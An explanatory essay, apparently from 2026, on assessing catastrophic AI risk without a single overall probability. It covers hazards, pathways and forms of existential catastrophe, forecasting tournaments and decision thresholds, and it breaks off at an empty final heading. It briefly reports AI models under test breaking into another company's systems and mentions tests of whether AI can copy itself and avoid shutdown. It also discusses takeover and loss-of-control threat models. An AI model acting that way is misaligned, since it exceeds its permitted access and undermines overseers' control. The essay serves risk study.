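# Assessing catastrophic AI risk without an overall probability estimate

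## What is being assessed, and what an overall probability would say

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence leads to harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, both call on developers to assess risks of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules largely leave the method open. Many people express their own assessment as a single number, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by some date. This overall probability estimate is popularly called P(doom). An assessor can also examine the parts of the risk and weigh them together without producing such an estimate.

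The overall probability became a public matter in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems act as people intend. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted a post in which Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI smarter than the sharpest human minds. Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the figure was his own and not the company's. He rated the risk from the models available at the time as low.

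People interpreted Hubinger's 10% very differently. Inside an AI laboratory, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outside, it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Readers need to know what kind of harm Hubinger had in mind and what kind of statement a 10% is before they can agree or disagree with him.

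### Risk, hazard and catastrophe

A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as an AI system that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A hazard leads to harm through a pathway, which is a causal chain from an AI system's properties or use to a catastrophic harm.

A case from July 2026 shows why the chain matters. CBS News reported that AI models OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The hazard and the break-in were real, but the harm fell far short of a catastrophe. An argument from this incident to human extinction needs several more steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe what these might be: the effects spread widely, people fail to intervene in time, the result is a disaster for civilization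 as a whole, and humanity then fails to preserve or recover what it needs. They insist that each step requires its own argument. Evidence for the first step doesn't establish the last. Human populations live far apart in very different conditions, so an argument for extinction would still have to explain how even an unprecedented global disaster could kill everyone.

A catastrophe, then, is harm on a very large scale from which recovery may still be possible. An existential catastrophe is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three forms of it:

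- Human extinction, in which no living member of the species remains.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse, in which people may survive but lose for good the capacity to restore a viable future.
- Permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilization is going and any realistic means of getting it back.

The last of these could happen without a disaster. People might hand one decision after another to AI systems, grow dependent on them, and eventually find that they could no longer reverse the arrangement, though they might be prosperous.

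In law, the threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's RAISE Act first set a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and later adopted California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

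Forecasters use other thresholds. The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which has AI systems forecast AI disasters. These range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of 10% of the world's population. That 10% is about 800 million people, or 16 million times California's threshold, and extinction would be 160 million times that threshold. Disempowerment can't be measured this way because it need not kill anyone.

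Someone can consistently think that a catastrophe by California's definition is almost certain within ten years and that extinction is very unlikely. Two people who both say "10% chance of catastrophe" may have different outcomes in mind and disagree about how likely each one is.

### Two meanings of probability

Suppose the outcome is clear: all humans die. What does it mean to give that 10%?

One kind of probability is a frequency, the share of many similar cases in which something happens. More than a million people die on the roads each year. HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* ("Will artificial intelligence wipe us out?") divides that by the world's population and gets a yearly chance of roughly 0.01%. This is crude, since the danger depends on where someone lives and how much they drive. A car insurer would use a reference class, a group of comparable cases such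 as drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that estimates of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, a variation small enough for selling insurance. There is no comparable class of past cases for estimating the chance of extinction through AI.

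The other kind of probability is a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is in a claim given what they know. Someone who gives a claim a 10% probability should be about as willing to bet on it as on drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Degrees of belief don't require repeated cases, but they must be consistent with one another and change by definite rules when evidence comes in.

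Hubinger's 10%, like anyone else's figure, can only be a degree of belief. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, says he thinks the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. But he knows of no quantitative model or reference class that would yield a number, and he calls any number "an expression of someone's subjective opinion." Such an opinion can still have value, but the listener has to ask what it is based on, which isn't necessary for a lottery ticket, whose odds can be calculated.

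### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty also comes from two different places. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

Take a woman who has just bought a used car and wonders whether it will break down within a year. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault. A faulty car of this type breaks down in 30% of cases and a sound one in 5%. Her probability of a breakdown is therefore

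0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

Her neighbour owns a well-studied model with no hidden faults. One in ten of these breaks down each year through ice, nails and bad luck, so he also says 10%.

The two figures call for different behaviour. The neighbour's uncertainty is all aleatoric (at least for practical purposes), and he gains nothing by paying for an inspection. He might buy breakdown cover. Much of hers is epistemic, and a mechanic can reduce it. Say the mechanic hears a rattle that 80% of faulty cars make and 20% of sound ones. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, her belief in a fault rises to

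(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%,

and her probability of a breakdown to 17.5%. Nothing about the car has changed.

Frequencies alone cannot describe what she doesn't know about her car. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that risk scientists therefore often express epistemic uncertainty as degrees of belief, sometimes given as a range.

Much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance. Whether today's alignment methods would work on a superintelligence, for example, is a fact about those methods that nobody knows yet, though research might uncover it. Other parts of the question are closer to chance, such as whether an attack happens on a day when the defenders are short-staffed. A reader can't tell from an overall estimate of 10% how much of the uncertainty is ignorance and how much is chance, and so can't tell whether to pay for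 research or for protection against bad luck.

Another difficulty is that uncertainty about a fault that many AI systems may share doesn't average out across them. Similarly, if a manufacturer may have built the same fault into every car, a hundred owners can't count on about ten breakdowns between them. They will see about five if the fault is absent, or about thirty if it is present.

### What an overall estimate has to fix

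Harford borrows two requirements for a forecast from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting: an objective measure of whether it has come true, and a deadline. Decision analysts have a stricter version, the clarity test, which a question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future could answer it without further definition. A forecast of AI catastrophe must also specify the cause, since people can die of many things in a period of rapid change, and how developers and governments respond to the danger.

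An invented example shows how much hangs on each. An assessor holds these beliefs:

- There is a 50% chance that an AI able to overpower humanity exists by September 2036, and a 10% chance that it exists by the end of 2030.
- If it exists, there is a 40% chance that people permanently lose control of it. This is an average of 60% if companies race ahead and 20% if they and governments take strict precautions, and the assessor thinks the two courses equally likely.
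- If people lose control, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies soon afterwards.
- Separately, there is a 1% chance that by September 2036 some group deliberately uses AI to kill everyone.

| What changes | The question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Does an AI outside human control kill everyone by September 2036? | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Outcome | Do people permanently lose control by then, whether or not they survive? | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% |
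| Date | Does an AI outside human control kill everyone by the end of 2030? | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2% |
| Cause | Does everyone die by September 2036 through loss of control or deliberate use? | 10% + 1% = 11% |
| Response | What is the starting figure if companies race ahead? | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15% |
| Response | What is it under strict precautions? | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5% |

The answers run from 2% to 20%, and the assessor hasn't changed a single belief.

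Slips of this kind happened within days of Hubinger's post. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) dated human extinction from AI to "this decade," which leaves a little over four years at most, while the article itself used "within the next decade," which leaves ten. Axios listed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate for human extinction next to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate for things going "really, really badly," which is a much broader outcome. Hubinger himself specified the outcome and the date fairly well, but he did not explain how AI would kill everyone, as Gulf Daily News observed. He also did not state, in the sentence containing the number, what he assumed about anyone's response. His ">10%" is only a lower bound, so it is consistent with both 11% and 90%.

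Real forecasts also vary with the date and cause specified. The AI forecasters in Harford's account put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

The response is the hardest of the four to specify. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about even if the world builds AI as fast and as easily as it can. He hopes the real figure is much lower because he expects people to be more careful, though he still thinks the risk is exceptionally high. Both the conditional estimate and the overall one are sensible, but they serve different purposes. A government deciding whether to act needs to compare the risk if it acts with the risk if it doesn't. An overall estimate already includes a guess about what the government will do, so if ministers relax because the figure is low, they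 may remove the precautions that made it low.

### The steps of an assessment without an overall number

An assessment can leave out an overall probability and still use numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses five levels of analysis from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At the lowest level, an analyst only identifies the worst case. At the highest, the analyst draws a family of curves showing the probability of each level of harm and how much confidence the estimates deserve. An assessment can analyze different parts of AI risk at different levels. Sienicki and Sienicki work at a low level, tracing pathways to extinction in detail and declining to estimate its probability. But Jackson and colleagues note that purely qualitative work on catastrophic AI risk is hard to use for setting thresholds or choosing between safeguards.

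An assessment can fall between these, using numbers where there is something to base them on. It has six steps, and their order matters because the decision determines which pathways are worth studying, and studying those pathways shows which quantities are worth estimating.

1. Start from the decision. The assessor sets down who has to choose, between which options and by when. Some choices depend only on whether the probability of harm lies above a break-even probability, the level above which a protective measure is worth its cost.
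2. Divide the risk into pathways, and each pathway into questions that someone could investigate: what sets it off, which barriers stand in its way, and what would have to fail.
3. Estimate the parts that can bear numbers. A sub-estimate is a probability, rate or quantity for one such part, for instance how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests in testing.
4. Assess diffuse hazards separately. These build up through gradual change, as when people slowly hand over authority to AI systems, and no single event marks their occurrence. A probability has nothing definite to attach to.
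5. State what is not known, how much of it further research could settle, and whether it could do so before the decision falls due.
6. Combine all this in a holistic judgement, a verdict that weighs the evidence together without a fixed formula. The assessor gives the reasons for it and names the findings that would change it.

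## How far overall estimates can be trusted

Since 2022, researchers have asked AI experts, practised forecasters, members of the public and, most recently, AI systems how likely a catastrophe is. The median answers for this century range from about 0.1% to 20%. Differences in the question explain some of that spread, but most of it remains when the question is the same.

### The main estimates

The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar subjects. Participants made their own forecasts, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The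 institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

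*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics in the spring of 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. At the start the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.10%. After eight weeks the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

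A survey asks less of each person but can reach many more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to consider two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

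| Who answered | What AI causes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts, 2023 | The same | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 2% |
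| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

The newest estimates are the automated forecasts that Harford describes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The automated estimate of the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 is below 5%, close to the human panel's estimates of 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. This agreement is weak confirmation, because an AI forecaster can find the published human estimates during its research.

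The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. A high figure may also refer to a much milder outcome than extinction. Experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but $100 billion in damage was enough to count as catastrophic.

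### Why argument did not close the gap

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of the tournament, neither specialists nor generalists had materially changed the other side's estimates, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. If one side had simply lacked information, this discussion should have brought the estimates together.

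The institute picked participants for the 2023 study because they disagreed, so the gap between the worried group's 25% and the sceptics' 0.10% doesn't represent expert opinion in general. The more important finding is that the gap shrank very little, even though the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

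They also searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One strong candidate was whether an organization such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected one of the best questions to narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40%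 for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

### Changing the way the question is asked

People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the institute asked members of the public about extinction in percentages and in odds of "1 in X". The answers in odds were about a million times lower, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

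The version with odds also gave examples of very unlikely events, which may explain some of the drop. Either way, many respondents evidently had no particular number in mind. They may have felt that extinction was "possible but very unlikely" and picked whatever seemed small on the scale they were given. A 1% chance looks small on a percentage scale but very large next to the odds of being struck by lightning.

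Experts and superforecasters use probabilities more often, and many had settled views before the tournament, so the format may affect them less. The institute did not test this in the tournament, but it later listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its research aims in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

Wording affected even AI researchers' estimates. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 10% among researchers asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and 5% among those asked about AI advances of any kind. Losing control is only one way AI could lead to that outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely from loss of control than from AI advances of any kind. The likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

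### Past cases and theories

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they start from the premise that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a number alone is not an explanation. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with comparable past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts. They argue that none of these is available for human extinction caused by AI, though they don't deny that a unique event can have a probability.

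Even an unprecedented event may belong to some class of past cases. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Tetlock points out that a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as such classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these cases give no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

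The 2023 study largely supports them. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Both are claims about past cases, and neither group could show that its cases were the right ones.

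Smaller AI disasters might be a better class, since there may soon be enough of them to count. Harford considers it an advantage that the automated forecasts include them. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

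But it is hard to extrapolate from small disasters to extinction. Scientists have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how frequency varies with energy well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has found a similar relationship between failures in a power grid and the loss of control over a superintelligence. Counting small disasters should improve estimates of accidents and attacks, but it may help very little with estimates of an AI takeover.

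The asteroid calculation works because it relies on physical theory, and theories of AI are much weaker. Several attempts to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need assume that it will need about as much as the brain, then make further assumptions about how much the brain uses. Even a correct answer would only help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

An assessor can still break the problem into premises. In an estimate that Hadshar includes for comparison, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for four premises and got about a 14% chance of AI systems seeking power by 2070 in ways that do something like a trillion dollars of damage. Separating the premises makes it easier to see where a reader disagrees with him, but the four probabilities, and therefore the 14%, still rest on his own judgement.

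A good model would not remove the guesswork either, because the model might be wrong. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is badly mistaken, and in that case would put the risk at 2%. The overall probability is

0.95 × 0.0001% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.1%.

This is a thousand times the model's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the analyst's two guesses.

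### What a track record can show

People trust a good weather forecaster without following the calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can earn this kind of trust for extinction forecasts. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, so F is the better forecaster. Under the logarithmic rule, a common scoring method that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, F and G would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

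So many questions are needed partly because F and G answer different ones, and luck on the ordinary questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%, so that luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough.

A test made up only of rare events needs far fewer. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. F's average advantage per question is about 0.0025, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is also about 0.0025. F has a 95% chance of being ahead after *n* questions when

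0.0025*n* = 1.645 × √(0.0025*n*),

which gives an *n* of about 1,100.

So a test can expose people who exaggerate how likely rare events are. But nobody has a thousand rare events similar enough to AI extinction for skill at predicting them to carry over to predicting extinction. The objection about track records is therefore the same as the objection about past cases, and it is strongest when stated that way.

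The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares some of the tournament's short-range forecasts with the outcomes on 38 of its 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

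These results favour the experts, but are easy to overstate. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The questions are not independent, since faster progress in language models probably lies behind all four outcomes. Counted as a single surprise, the outcomes favour the experts by a factor of about three. If the questions were independent, that factor would be about 65.

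These results also concern the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the risk. The 2026 panel's experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. By that reasoning, people who underestimated progress in 2022 have some reason to raise their estimates of the danger. But the results give no direct evidence about whether people would lose control of a very capable system.

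The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, expecting green hydrogen to be cheaper and more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than actually happened. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, although the median forecast was considerably better than the typical individual's. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

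This weakens one piece of advice from Narayanan and Kapoor, written before these results came out, that anyone who gave the estimates any weight should prefer the forecasting experts to the AI experts. The resolved questions don't support that preference for AI. Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, give it only weak support. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores had a median estimate of only 0.088% for extinction by 2100, but superforecasters owed their better scores to predicting other superforecasters, as Hadshar points out, and they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another.

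### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are inflated. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take part in forecasting it. The tournament's figures give this some support. About 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have taken the subject most seriously.

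Their argument from scoring is less convincing. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives something a probability of zero takes an infinite penalty if it happens. They conclude that an uncertain forecaster scores best by answering from the upper end of the range. They specify in a note that the rule rewards giving the mean of the range, which can be well above the median.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.08%. The mean is the right figure for anyone who has to act, just as someone with a used car has to allow for a fault that is probably not there. A scoring rule that leads forecasters to report the mean is therefore not causing an error.

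A more basic objection, from a reader who commented on the essay, is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. That makes it hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the danger, but argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom.

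That is a principle about the burden of proof, and many people will accept it, but it doesn't make a low estimate any better supported. An official who rejects Hubinger's 10% estimate for lack of evidence can't then use the same lack to treat the risk as negligible.

### What an unreliable number can still tell us

Forecasts made in words have problems too. As Harford recalls, Tetlock found that many experts made predictions too vague for anyone to hold them to account. "There may soon be a crisis" is hard to prove wrong. Someone who says 10% by 2036 has at least given a figure that others can question and compare with the same person's forecast next year. But nobody can check an extinction forecast against the outcome, so forecasters have to be held to account mostly for their reasons.

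People can also misunderstand one another when they give numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

The newest criticisms would apply even to an accurate estimate. Harford describes a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even from a perfectly accurate forecast, the company could not have learned that people would want laptops and game consoles. Similarly, people could not learn from a correct probability of catastrophe what form the catastrophe would take or what might prevent it.

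Breakthrough Journal, whose contributors have long been sceptical of environmental predictions of catastrophe, objects to using extinction as the standard. It cites a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war might still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, and a government that looked only at the probability of extinction would ignore those deaths. This is a fair criticism of much of the public debate, but less so of the tournament, where participants separately estimated the probability that 10% of humanity would die.

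A government can't use the estimates to tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, because they are too unreliable. But the evidence suggests they carry some information. The 2023 study found that the disagreement was mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The 2026 panel showed that its experts think much depends on the speed of progress. Comparisons between risks may also be more reliable than the absolute figures. The philosopher Toby Ord put existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 10%, far above the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but both ranked AI above nuclear war and nuclear war above natural causes.

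The tournament also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, though their median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

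## Which decisions need a probability

People usually ask for a probability of catastrophe because they have to decide something, such as whether to fund a research programme or halt a training run. Decision analysts advise them to start by finding the threshold probability at which their choice would change. If every plausible estimate lies on the same side of that threshold, they don't need a better estimate to make the choice. Suppose a minister would pay for an inspection programme at any risk above 0.05%, and her advisers' estimates run from 0.1% to 25%. She can approve the programme even though the estimates differ by a factor of 250.

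### The break-even probability

Without a protective measure, there is a probability *p* of a loss *L*. The expected loss, which is the average over many cases with the same odds, is *pL*. The measure costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk, so the probability falls to (1 − *r*)*p*. The measure therefore saves *rpL* on average, and is worth its cost if *rpL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* ÷ (*rL*).

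The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

Take a loss of $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's economic output, and a measure that removes a fifth of the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion, it breaks even at

$10 billion ÷ (0.2 × $100 trillion) = 0.05%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median sceptic's initial estimate was 0.1% and the median worried participant's was 25%. Both should want this measure, without having to settle their disagreement first. But if it costs $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 5%, which lies between their estimates, so the disagreement matters a great deal.

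| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.1%? | Worth it at 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 5% | No | Yes |
| $6 trillion | 30% | No | No |

With these values, the two groups disagree only about measures that cost between $20 billion and $5 trillion.

A low price isn't enough to justify a measure, because *r* may be tiny. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a set of safety rules for the most advanced AI models. In a statement published with it, the independent experts who led the drafting called for a team of 200 to implement the EU's AI Act. Suppose such a team costs $50 million a year, or $500 million over ten years. If its work removes 1% of the risk, the break-even probability is again 0.05%. If its work removes only 0.1%, the break-even probability is 0.5%, and the sceptics should reject the proposal.

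The decision depends on *rp*, the amount by which the measure lowers the probability, and not on *p* alone. Spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the $100 trillion loss by at least 0.01 percentage points, whatever the starting probability. People who disagree widely about the risk can therefore support the same measure. A pessimist may put the risk at 25% because she thinks the problem is very hard, and for the same reason expect a given safety test to remove only a thousandth of the risk. An optimist may put the risk at 0.1% but think that most of it comes from carelessness, so that the same test would remove half. The test lowers the probability by 0.025 points by her estimate and 0.05 points by his, so he has twice as much reason to pay for it.

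A government can rank measures against the same catastrophe by cost per share of risk removed, *C* ÷ *r*, because the probability *p* and the loss *L* are the same for all of them. It needs a probability only to decide how many of the measures to fund and how much money to leave for hospitals or pandemic preparedness.

### Where the formula breaks down

Protective measures can do harm. If one country restricts its AI companies, for instance, a less careful developer elsewhere may take the lead. The expected harm from such side effects is part of a measure's cost. Suppose the $10 billion measure also raises the chance of a different $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That adds $100 billion to the measure's expected cost and raises the break-even probability from 0.05% to 0.55%. The sceptics should now reject a measure they would have accepted, even though nobody's view of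 the original risk has changed. If a measure increases the very risk it is meant to reduce, *r* is negative and no probability can justify it.

The size of the loss is also disputable. One year of world output is far too low a value for the death of everyone alive. At $1 million a life, about a tenth of what American regulators commonly use, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The $1 trillion measure would then break even at a probability of about 0.06%, just below the sceptics' estimate. The two groups could therefore agree on this measure by agreeing on the value of a life, even if they still disagreed about the probability.

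Some people also count all the generations that would never be born, which can make the loss as large as they like. If the loss has no upper limit, the break-even probability is zero, and any measure with any chance of helping seems worthwhile however much it costs. But the same reasoning can support opposite measures, such as stopping AI because it might kill everyone or speeding it up because it might prevent some other extinction. When both sides of the comparison are infinite, the formula can't show which is better, so a decision-maker has to cap the loss or use another rule.

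The timing of a loss also matters, because governments usually give less weight to costs and benefits further in the future. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a loss in 2100 counts for less than a quarter as much as the same loss today. This raises the break-even probability of the $10 billion measure to a little over 0.2%, which is above the sceptics' estimate. Even if the margin seems comfortable, an assessor should therefore check whether it holds for several values of *r*, *L* and the discount rate before calling the dispute irrelevant.

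### The case for a single probability

Some philosophers and statisticians think a person who declines to give a probability has one anyway. Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, proposed in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* that the bets people are willing to take measure their degrees of belief. He also showed that someone whose degrees of belief are inconsistent can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. For example, someone who pays 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever the weather.

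The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the fullest version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started only with preferences between options and set out rules he thought any rational person would follow. One is that the person can rank any two options, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on events in which both give the same result. Savage proved that anyone who follows all his rules chooses as if she had a single probability for each event and one scale of value, and always picked the option with the highest expected value.

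Each measure the minister funds or rejects helps to reveal the probability she is acting on. If she doesn't state it, neither she nor Parliament can check it, and she may assume 10% in one decision and 0.01% in another without noticing. Stating it would let her energy, health and defence departments work from the same assumption.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued against giving a range instead. Suppose a woman is offered two bets on some claim, one straight after the other, and knows that both are coming:

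- Bet A pays her $15 if the claim is false and costs her $10 if it is true.
- Bet B pays her $15 if the claim is true and costs her $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever happens. A person with a single probability always takes at least one, since A is favourable at any probability below 60% and B at any probability above 40%. But suppose the woman gives only a range, from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $5 on average at 80%, and bet B loses $7.50 on average at 10%. If she refuses any bet that loses money on average at some probability in her range, she turns down both and misses a certain $5. Elga thought that a theory of rational belief should rule out refusing both bets, and that rules for choosing with a range either fail to do so or have other faults.

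### Choosing with a range

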